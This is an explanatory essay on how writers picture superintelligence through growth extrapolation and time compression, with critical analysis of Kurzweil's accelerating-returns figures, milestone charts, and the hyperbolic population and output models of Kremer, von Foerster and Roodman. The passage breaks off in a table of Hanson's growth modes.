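# Picturing superintelligence through growth extrapolation and time compression

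## What are the two pictures, and what could they tell us?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Since none exists to observe, writers on the subject describe it using things people already know. Some use growth extrapolation, which carries a measured past trend in technology or output into the future. Others use time compression, which starts from the working life of a researcher and describes fast progress as many years of ordinary progress made in a few calendar years.

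For an example of growth extrapolation, take the year 2125. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask their readers to imagine every scientific, intellectual and technological development that would exist by then if progress kept to roughly its pace of the last hundred years. The century to 2025 began without penicillin or digital computers and ended with genetic engineering and deep learning, so the technology of 2125 ought to lie about as far from ours again. (They go on to pack the whole century into ten years, which turns the extrapolation into a compression.)

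Time compression means picturing a researcher who does years of thinking in a day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a computer emulation of a human brain runs ten thousand times faster than the original and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, the emulation would do about 27 years of thinking in a day.

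The two pictures might give people some sense of what superintelligence would be like if it arrived, but neither is an argument that it will arrive. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) prints a chart of world output, which stays flat for ten thousand years and then rises almost vertically, but he says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on such curves.

### Superintelligence and its three forms

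The definition of superintelligence has been fairly stable for almost thirty years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in almost every area, from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and one person does far better at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

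The range of domains in which a superintelligence outperforms people matters as much as how far it outperforms them. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture otherwise critical of Bostrom, points out that computers have long beaten people in narrow domains such as arithmetic and chess. A definition that required superhuman performance in only one domain would therefore include a pocket calculator. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, grades performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all people most of the time, and than most people all of the time), strongly superhuman or optimal, where no better performance is possible. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. It still wouldn't win at everything, because people can also perform optimally in some domains. A careful child, for example, can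 play tic-tac-toe perfectly and would draw with it.

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that its members can split up, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
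- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. The usual analogy is the difference between people and other animals: no amount of extra time gets a dog to algebra.

Bostrom ruled out companies as superintelligences in 1998, and present companies don't qualify as collective superintelligences either. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a short reference entry, requires the group as a whole to vastly outperform every existing cognitive system across many very general domains, and no present company comes close to that.

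Bostrom also claims that a superintelligence of any one form could, given time, develop the technology to build the other two. Wilks finds this odd. He argues that although processors have become enormously faster, AI improved because of better theories, algorithms and capacity, not because of speed alone. That is a fair point about processors, but a processor can't do research, whereas Bostrom's speed superintelligence starts out able to do everything a human researcher can. The dispute depends on how much a field improves when more thinking goes into it, and economists have an equation for that.

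### Four things that a picture might convey

Someone who has just heard about 2125, or about the thesis written in an afternoon, may come away feeling that they now understand superintelligence better. Better in what respect, though? There are at least four things they could have learned:

1. The pace of change in the world, meaning how much that is new arrives in each calendar year and how long people have to respond to it.
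2. The technology that would exist: the machines, medicines and theories on hand at some date, however quickly they came.
3. The gap in ability between the system and people, task by task, in something like Yudkowsky's grades.
4. What the system's thinking is like, for instance whether it is ordinary human thought speeded up or includes ideas that no person could follow.

These are easy to confuse with one another. A description of the technology of 2125 would be the same whether that technology took a hundred years to arrive or ten. A large enough number of ordinary researchers might produce fast change without a brilliant mind among them. A system could outclass every human at every intellectual task while the world outside looked much the same for years, because construction and trials would still take time. And two systems could be equally far ahead of people on every test while thinking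 in quite different ways.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The phrase "if progress continues" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the kind of growth. The three quantities below all start at 1 and are shown every twenty years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 3 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 60 | 4 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
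| 100 | 6 | 32 | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so its percentage rate falls, here from 100% over the first twenty years to 20% over the last. Exponential growth keeps a constant percentage rate, so it doubles at a fixed interval, here every twenty years.

Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises with the level. The column follows the formula 100/(100 − t), where t is the year, and its growth rate in per cent per year equals its level: 1% when the quantity is 1, 2% at 2, 5% at 5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 50 years, the next 25, then 12.5, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 100 years, so the formula goes to infinity in year 100. No real quantity can do that, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before its date. Hyperbolic growth is awkward for forecasters because it looks modest until shortly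 before that date. In year 80 the quantity has only just caught up with the linear one and is less than a third of the exponential one. It overtakes the exponential one in about year 97.

Exponential growth can also follow a stepped pattern, in which a long period with a roughly constant doubling time (a growth mode) gives way to another with a much shorter doubling time. Bostrom treats the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions as two such changes.

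### Technology on a scale

All of this requires a number for the level of technology, which has no natural unit. The common stand-in is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output growth. Suppose a country's output grows by 3% in a year, while hours worked grow by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%. If labour earns 60% of national income and capital 40%, the extra hours account for 0.6 percentage points of the growth and the extra capital for 1.2. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth, which economists broadly attribute to better ways of doing things.

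TFP growth is a remainder, so any error in the figures used to calculate it carries over. In that example, changing labour's assumed share from 60% to 70% raises TFP growth from 1.2% to 1.4%, even though nothing in the country has changed. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, stress that TFP is inferred, so the result depends on the factor shares, the treatment of education, the estimate of real output and whatever else the economist includes in the model. TFP is also narrower than what many people mean by progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse count scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances too. Their list for the last century includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which must have had little effect on output per worker in 1931.

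With a scale like this, we can use a year of progress as a unit, meaning the advance made in one calendar year at a stated reference rate. In the opening example, the technology of 2125 is a hundred years of progress away, with the last century's average rate as the reference.

To measure growth in years of progress, we need to state the reference rate and whether the gains compound. With compounding growth of 1% a year, a hundred years of progress multiply TFP by 2.7. At 2% a year, they multiply it by 7.2. If each year instead adds 1% of the *starting* level, a hundred years only double it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) take the compounding view in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define an idea as something that raises incomes by a certain percentage rather than a certain number of dollars, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. They acknowledge that this definition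 is one of convenience. Most people who talk of "decades of progress in a few years" implicitly use it or something like it. With compounding and a 1% reference rate, ten years of progress in one calendar year means growth of about 10.5% in that year.

### Serial and parallel work

Research effort is the amount of research work done, which the literature on AI measures in human-researcher equivalents. MacAskill and Moorhouse define the research effort of AI systems as the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution.

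This is handy, but it obscures the difference between having more researchers and having faster ones. Work is parallel when many people can do its steps at once, and serial when each step must wait for the one before it. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one.

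Most projects combine serial work, which has to be done in sequence, with work that can be divided among people. If a job takes one person 100 hours, and 20 of those hours are serial, ten people who waste no time talking to each other need 28 hours, which is the 20 serial hours plus a tenth of the other 80. A thousand people still need slightly more than 20 hours, while one person working ten times as fast needs 10. Members of a group know different things and try different approaches, which is an advantage, though a single fast mind could in principle vary its approach too. A company with twice the computing power for running its AI models already faces this choice, since it can run twice as many copies, give each copy twice as long a chain of reasoning, or do some of both.

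### The idea production function

An idea production function links the growth of technology to research effort and to the level that technology has already reached. The standard form goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

(dA/dt)/A = α S^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, for which TFP often stands in, and S is research effort. The left side is the growth rate of A, the amount added per unit of time divided by the amount already there. α is a constant that sets the scale. (Erdil and colleagues, whose survey covers the ways of estimating the equation, write θ for α and I for S.)

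The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers at a given moment raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, as when two teams race to the same result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, and doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort.

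The exponent β determines how past progress affects future research. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so a fixed number of researchers produces a falling percentage growth rate.

If S is fixed, the same three shapes of growth appear again. When β is 0, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. When β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so A grows linearly, rising by the same amount every year. When β is −1, ideas get easier to find in proportion to how many there are, and A follows a hyperbola like the one in the table. In the simplest version, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate equals α times S. Bloom and colleagues note that many growth models assume this, and they use it as the hypothesis to test.

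When β is above 0, technology can grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps rising. The right side of the equation stays constant only if S^λ grows as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of technology equals λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Economists call this ratio r, the returns to research effort. If r is 0.5, 4% annual growth in research effort supports 2% annual growth in technology.

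The equation has two weaknesses. First, S is a single number, so the equation treats ten researchers the same as one researcher at ten times the speed unless someone adjusts the count by hand, and the arithmetic of serial work suggests that they are not the same. Second, the data only loosely constrain the equation's parameters. Any measure of research effort should at least explain growth better than setting λ to 0, which assumes that research effort makes no difference. Erdil and colleagues report that in practice often no available measure passes this test. Poor measures and short data series are a likelier explanation than research having no effect on technology, but they still leave a good deal of guesswork in any particular value of λ or β.

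## What does projecting past technological progress forward show?

The best-known extrapolations of technology use the rate of progress directly, without the economists' equation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most influential one in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which claimed that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He argued that most people expect only a hundred because they take an "intuitive linear" view, assuming that change will continue at its present speed. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so even people who have lived through decades of acceleration tend to extrapolate from the last few years.

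In *The AI Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) imagines bringing a man from 1750 to the present, where the shock kills him. To give someone else the same fatal shock, the man would have to bring a person to 1750 from about 12,000 BC. That person, in turn, would have to go back more than 100,000 years further, to find someone who had never seen fire or heard language. Urban calls the amount of progress needed to cause such a shock a "Die Progress Unit". That much progress took over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years after the start of farming, and a couple of hundred years after the Industrial Revolution.

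Urban arrived at these spans by imagining how people would react, so they illustrate acceleration but don't measure it. A stepped pattern, with one pace each for hunting, farming and industry, fits them about as well as a smooth curve does. They also don't clearly show how long the next span will be, since the second is about an eighth as long as the first and the third is perhaps a fiftieth as long as the second. Kurzweil gives a specific rate, which makes his claim easier to check.

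### Where the 20,000 years come from

Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the world makes one year of progress per calendar year in 2000, it makes two in 2010, four in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. The total for the century depends on which rate we give to each decade. If every decade counts at its closing rate, the sum is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

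Using the rate at the start of each decade gives 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512) = 10,230 years of progress, and using a continuously rising rate gives about 14,800. Using the rate at the end of each decade gives too high a total, because it applies that rate to the whole decade.

Kurzweil probably used closing rates all the same, since they reproduce two of his other figures. He expected a century of progress in 25 calendar years, which is 20 years from the first decade, 40 from the second and 40 from half of the third. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, also put the whole twentieth century at about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, which is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on back to 1900. (The fit isn't perfect. The book has the next 20 years of progress taking 14 calendar years and the 20 after that taking 7, where closing rates would give 10 and 5.)

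The choice between opening and closing rates changes the answer by a factor of two. The doubling time matters far more, as the continuous version shows:

| Doubling time of the rate | Rate in 2100 (2000 = 1) | Years of progress, 2000–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No doubling | 1 | 100 |
| 30 years | 10 | about 390 |
| 20 years | 32 | about 890 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | about 14,800 |
| 5 years | about 1 million | about 7.6 million |

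So the 20,000-year figure is only a restatement of the ten-year doubling. Half of those years fall in the 2090s, after nine doublings that would all have to happen on schedule.

It is also unclear how much technology improves in a year of progress. If each year adds 1% of the starting level, 20,460 years raise the level about 206-fold, and growth eventually settles at around 7% a year, which is exponential. If each year instead adds 1% of the level already reached, the same 20,460 years multiply it by about 10^88, which is more than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. This second kind of growth is faster than exponential, because the percentage rate doubles every decade, though unlike hyperbolic growth it never reaches infinity. Kurzweil describes computing this way. By his figures, the computer speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years early in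 the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end.

Kurzweil's claim is also easy to misstate. The Long Now Foundation (2005), summarizing one of his talks, wrote that the coming century will bring changes equivalent to the *last* 20,000 years, rather than 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. By his own figures, human progress over the last 20,000 years amounts to little more than 20 years at that rate, so the two versions differ by a factor of nearly a thousand.

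Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a short blog post, points out that projecting Kurzweil's ten-year doubling backwards would make the decade from 1992 to 2002 equal to all human progress before it. Kurzweil could answer that doublings used to take longer, and he does believe that the acceleration is itself speeding up. But his figure for the twentieth century uses the ten-year doubling all the way back to 1900, which implies that half of the century's progress came in the 1990s. I doubt many historians would rate that decade, which produced the Web and most of the work on the human genome, as equal to the previous ninety years, which produced aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power, the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure.

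*Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a mailing-list post from around the time of the essay, fitted a curve to the 20,000-year claim and got 237 years of progress between 2000 and 2040. With the starting point moved back to 1960, the same curve predicts 237 years of progress by 2000, a figure that looked much less impressive to a person who remembered those decades. A 2005 discussion at Econlib applied the doubling to productivity growth. If productivity grew by 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, it should grow by 7% a year in the decade to 2015 and by 14% in the decade to 2025. American productivity growth never came close to those rates.

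### The milestone charts

Kurzweil's main evidence for acceleration across all of history is a set of charts. Each chart plots a list of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, by how long ago each event happened and how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line.

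The physicist Theodore Modis assembled much of the data by merging lists from many sources into 28 clusters of events. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, prints their dates, and the last eight show what the straight line means:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Wait for the next | Wait as a share of the time left to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
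| Democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
| Printing, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Steam engine, French and American revolutions | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Transistor, DNA, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – |

Except for the last pair of events, the gap between one event and the next is roughly half the time that remained before 2000. This is hyperbolic growth, as *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* also observes, and it goes to infinity at the date from which the list maker counts backwards.

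Kurzweil had placed the Singularity, his name for a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, about forty years ahead. When the book came out, the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's chart in Washington Monthly (2005) and found that the Singularity should already be arriving. Kurzweil emailed back that a chart with a logarithmic time axis can't be extended. The next year, when the writer Kevin Kelly cited Drum's version, Kurzweil (2006) added in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the charts show only that there has been acceleration.

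He is right about the extension, but then the charts can't support the ten-year doubling either. He refers Kelly to a different chart, with ordinary calendar time along the bottom, as the kind one can extend. It plots how many years a paradigm shift or the adoption of an invention takes. Adoption times are a poor substitute for a rate of progress, since people can take up inventions faster without inventing any more of them. (His date for the Singularity, 2045, has another source altogether. The research group AI Impacts traces it largely to a projection of computing power.)

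The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether the apparent acceleration in such milestones comes from drawing a line through arbitrarily chosen events. Kurzweil responds that he combined fifteen lists, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same trend. Modis, who collected the lists, is less confident in them. Only twelve of the fifteen were independent, one consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, which he added himself.

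More lists wouldn't fix the main problem, which is that everyone who makes them lives in the same era and remembers it best. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts (2006)*, a blog post, argues that the pattern appears automatically when people anchor their timelines to the present. Someone who names a few events each from the last century, the last thousand years and the last ten thousand will produce roughly Kurzweil's line whatever happened. Modis wonders about this too at the end of his chapter. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he doubted that anyone would think so in a thousand years.

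We know without a chart that Stone Age technology changed more slowly than ours, because stone tools stayed much the same for immense periods. But the line on the chart would look about the same whether or not progress was speeding up, so we can't use it to measure how much progress sped up.

### S-curves and what comes after them

Modis has another objection, which applies to any exponential trend. Growth in a limited space, such as rabbits in a fenced field, follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears a ceiling. In the simplest case, the logistic curve, growth depends both on the amount already there and on the room left:

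dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

X is the quantity, M is the ceiling and α is the initial growth rate. When X is tiny compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. When X reaches a tenth of M, the percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which is easy to miss in noisy data. Modis calculates that the exponential and the S-curve differ by 15% once the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling. Cumulative oil production in the United States fitted an exponential about as well as an S-curve from 1859 to 1951, after which the two curves diverged.

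Kurzweil had already accepted this for individual technologies. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. He claims that a new technology takes over when an old one flattens, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. Computing is his best example. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines and found that the trend continued through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. These four transitions are decent evidence that computing can keep improving after one method reaches its limits. They don't guarantee a fifth, and Kurzweil told Kelly that a forecaster has to check that a successor is available. They are also little evidence about progress in medicine or construction.

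Modis replies that the chain has a ceiling too, because small S-curves together form a large one, as when Italy's railways spread in three waves. That may be true, but the height of the large curve is very hard to find. Modis fits one S-curve to world population since 1900, and it flattens this century on a chart that stops at ten billion people. He fits another to population since the time of Christ, and its ceiling is 1,750 billion, reached around the year 2700, with an error of up to 75% either way. A forecaster who knows only that growth will follow an S-curve doesn't know whether it will stop next decade or centuries from now.

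Modis did make forecasts that could distinguish between the two views. An exponential fitted to his milestones put the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. An S-shaped trend put the next in 2033 and the one after in 2078. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that the three early milestones never came, and takes this as confirmation that there will be no Singularity. Their absence counts against the exponential, but Kurzweil had already rejected extrapolations of that kind. The result also depends on who decides what counts as a milestone. MacAskill and Moorhouse end their century of progress with deep learning, which took off in the same decade in which Modis found no milestones.

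### From a distant century to a superintelligence

Even if the doubling did hold, we would need a reason to think that we can learn about a superintelligence from the technology of some distant century.

Kurzweil's own growth curve already includes AI. Critics told him that the acceleration would have to stop once change became too fast for people to follow. He answered that machine intelligence would take over from human intelligence and keep it going. The later doublings therefore depend on something like a superintelligence, so we can't use them to work out what a superintelligence could do. His most vivid example has the same weakness. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium. The speed alone accounts for the millennium, so the extra intelligence plays no part in the calculation.

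An extrapolation of purely human progress, like the technology of 2125 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's opening question, avoids that circularity. But it assumes that an AI would develop the same technology as a human civilisation. A century of human progress includes billions of people using new products and reporting problems with them, drug trials that last for years, and many lucky accidents in laboratories. An AI without all that might get far ahead in mathematics and software while medicine lagged behind. It might also find things that people would never have found, even in a thousand years. "The technology of 2125" could therefore overestimate an AI's output in some fields and underestimate it in others.

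We also can't tell from a number of years what the technology would be. Kurzweil describes a debate in which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology, tiny devices that build copies of themselves, was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but expected that progress to take only 25 calendar years, which would make the devices due about now. People thinking about nanotechnology had come up with the device and estimated its difficulty, and the extrapolation changed only the date.

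At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said it would take five to ten years. His doubling rule would turn fifty years of progress into about 18 or 22 calendar years, depending on how you count, so he must have got his answer elsewhere. He had pointed to experiments on mice and to drugs already in development.

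Urban's time-travel story has a different problem because it contains no intellect greater than a human's. The man from 1750 dies at the sight of things that people built with brains much like his own. If he had survived, he could have gone to school and learned how most of them worked. His shock does give a good sense of how far technology can move in 265 years. Urban introduces a greater intellect through a separate argument, which Kottke (2015) quotes in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*: an AI about as clever as a village idiot improves itself until it matches Einstein, and then makes bigger improvements because it is cleverer. The strength of that argument does not depend on the time-travel story.

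## Which curve has long-run growth followed, and what does each curve imply?

Nobody can measure technology over ten thousand years, but historians do have rough estimates of how many people lived and how much they produced. Economists have fitted several different curves to those estimates. The curves can agree about the present and still give very different futures, as they do here for an output of 1 that is growing at 2% a year today:

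| Years from now | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 49 | 1.98 | 2.6 | 50 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 100 | 3 | 7.2 | no value |

Output grows by 0.02 a year in the linear column and by 2% a year in the exponential one. In the hyperbolic column, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so output after t years is 1/(1 − 0.02t). After ten years, the highest figure is only 4% above the lowest, and historical statistics are rarely accurate enough to detect a difference that small. A forecaster therefore needs a very long data series or a good theory to choose between the curves.

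The growth rate can also rise less than proportionally with output. The general formula is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is output, s sets the scale, and B is the scale effect. When B is 0, growth is exponential. Any B above 0 takes output to infinity, after 1/(B × today's growth rate) years. At 2% growth, that means 50 years if B is 1 and 100 years if B is 0.5.

### More people, more ideas

Why would growth speed up as the world gets bigger? Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argues that more people have more ideas. His basic model assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore make technology grow twice as fast:

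(dA/dt)/A = g × p

A is technology, p is population and g is research productivity per person. Kremer also assumes, following Malthus, that technology limits population. When a better plough raises incomes above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence. The growth rate of population is then proportional to the growth rate of technology, which is proportional to population. So the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives a hyperbola with B equal to 1.

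Kremer argues that because ideas cross borders, the population that matters is everyone in contact with one another, not the population of a single country. On this view, China and India aren't counterexamples, even though they had huge populations and stayed poor for a long time. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it can use technologies invented by at least as many people. Kremer therefore compares societies that had no contact with one another, and finds that those with more people at the start had faster growth in technology and population. But there are only a handful of such societies, and they differed in many ways besides population.

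His main evidence is a table of world population. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold, from 4 million to 3 billion, while its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2%. The two increases match well, given that the theory is so simple and covers twelve thousand years.

The theory also holds if ideas get harder to find. Kremer considers a case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage (β = 1 in the idea production function). Population growth then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population. This growth is slower than before but still faster than exponential, because the number of inventors keeps increasing.

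### Friday, 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois had fitted a hyperbola to population more than thirty years earlier. They reasoned that crowding hurts most animals, which compete for food, whereas people can talk to each other and cooperate against nature. A larger human population might therefore grow faster. From 24 estimates covering the time of Christ to 1958, they got

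N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is world population and t is the year. It reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking. They did have a serious point about food, however. As TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960, von Foerster expected technology to keep feeding everyone, so that people would be squeezed to death instead of starving.

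We can put dates into the formula and compare the results with Kremer's table up to 1990 and with modern estimates after that:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6.1 |
| mid-2025 | 131 | about 8.2 |

For decades the world's population was ahead of the formula. Umpleby's 1987 piece in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway between the original paper and doomsday. The actual population and the formula diverged around 2000, as the physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out. By mid-2025 the formula's figure was too high by a factor of 16. The original paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years on the date, but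 moving doomsday to 2032 still gives about 27 billion people in 2025.

The growth rate had started falling much earlier. In the formula, annual growth is about 99% divided by the number of years left, or 1.7% for 1968. Actual growth that year was 2.1%, the highest ever, and Roodman notes that it has since fallen by half. Under the formula, it would have reached 72% by mid-2025.

Technology did keep feeding people, so that part of the theory held up. The part that failed was Malthus's assumption that people who can afford more children will have them. As countries got richer, parents had fewer children and spent more on each one, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Von Foerster and his colleagues had thought that stopping population growth would take something like heavy taxes on large families. In most countries it happened without them. (None of this has stopped the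 date from spreading on social media this year as a genuine doomsday prediction, according to LatestLY's *End of the World on Friday, November 13, 2026*.)

### From population to output

Output can grow without more people, so economic growth need not slow when population growth does. Roodman tracks gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, the total for 4 million people with a subsistence income of $400 each. It ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion.

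A plague or a lucky invention affects later growth, but earlier researchers mostly fitted a smooth curve to long-run growth data and treated the deviations as noise. Roodman therefore uses a method from financial mathematics in which random shocks arrive continuously and affect later output. He estimates the parameters that make the recorded history most likely, then simulates 10,000 histories. Output takes off before 3000 BC in some simulations and still has not taken off by AD 5000 in others.

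The equation made infinite output all but certain, although he had hoped that its randomness would make it merely possible. Starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69. That last figure comes from the best-fitting version of the equation. It allows for random shocks but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, which is by far the most likely reason for the forecast to fail.

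*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the essay, puts the scale effect B at 0.55. By a rough calculation that leaves out the shocks, a curve with that scale effect that becomes infinite in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only 3.7% a year. If we keep the scale effect and start from the actual growth rate, the curve becomes infinite in the late 2060s instead. The date is therefore quite sensitive to twenty years of ordinary growth, even though the data cover twelve thousand years.

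Roodman tests the model himself by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations that started from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than the model predicted, while all four data points since 1990 were lower. The Industrial Revolution was therefore too sudden to fit a smooth hyperbola, and recent growth has been too slow and steady.

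The theoretical case is stronger than the forecast. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills all double, output doubles, as if there were a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, output doubles again, to 4. The economy now has four times the output to invest, so each input gains four units instead of one, going from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

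Standard growth models avoid this because they assume steady growth. In the model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, technology and labour grow at fixed rates whatever happens to output. Roodman finds that once output can affect every input, constant growth almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, output takes off and then collapses.

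Yet growth in the richest and most advanced countries has been remarkably constant. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. A common explanation is that steady population growth supplies steadily more researchers, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Roodman thinks this steadiness needs explaining at least as much as the acceleration does, and that it might be a pause lasting a century or two.

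### How good are the ancient figures?

Kremer's population series and Roodman's output series both depend heavily on the same population figures, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally made numbers up. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence before 1800, so historians estimate output for that period largely by multiplying population by a constant. The two series are therefore less independent than they seem.

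The researcher Ben Garfinkel examined these sources in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of steady acceleration.

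Kremer's population data do not fit his theory well between 4000 BC and AD 1. Population rose from 7 million to 170 million over that period, so if the growth rate were proportional to population, it should have risen 24-fold. Instead it went from 0.07% a year to 0.06%. It was higher at times in between, but never by much more than a factor of two. Most of the fit between Kremer's theory and his data comes from comparing the very distant past with the last few centuries, and a one-time transition to faster growth would produce that fit too.

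In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman replied that the growth rate doesn't have to be exactly proportional to the size of the economy, because any scale effect above zero is enough for an eventual explosion. This is true, but it makes the claim harder to test, since a small scale effect is even harder to rule out with poor data than a large one. Roodman also conceded that the data are so bad that sophisticated statistics may add little to an informal argument.

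Popular versions tend to leave out this uncertainty. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a widely read retelling, claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite output around the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two. That economist would also have needed population data for the whole world. The predicted date also depends on the period used. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, extrapolating from AD 0 to 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, from 500 to 1000 gives around 2100, and from 1300 to 1950 gives the late twentieth century.

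### Growth in steps

If growth rises in jumps, with steady exponential growth in between, the hyperbola is only a smooth line drawn over a staircase. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits that staircase to two million years of estimated world output:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
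| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
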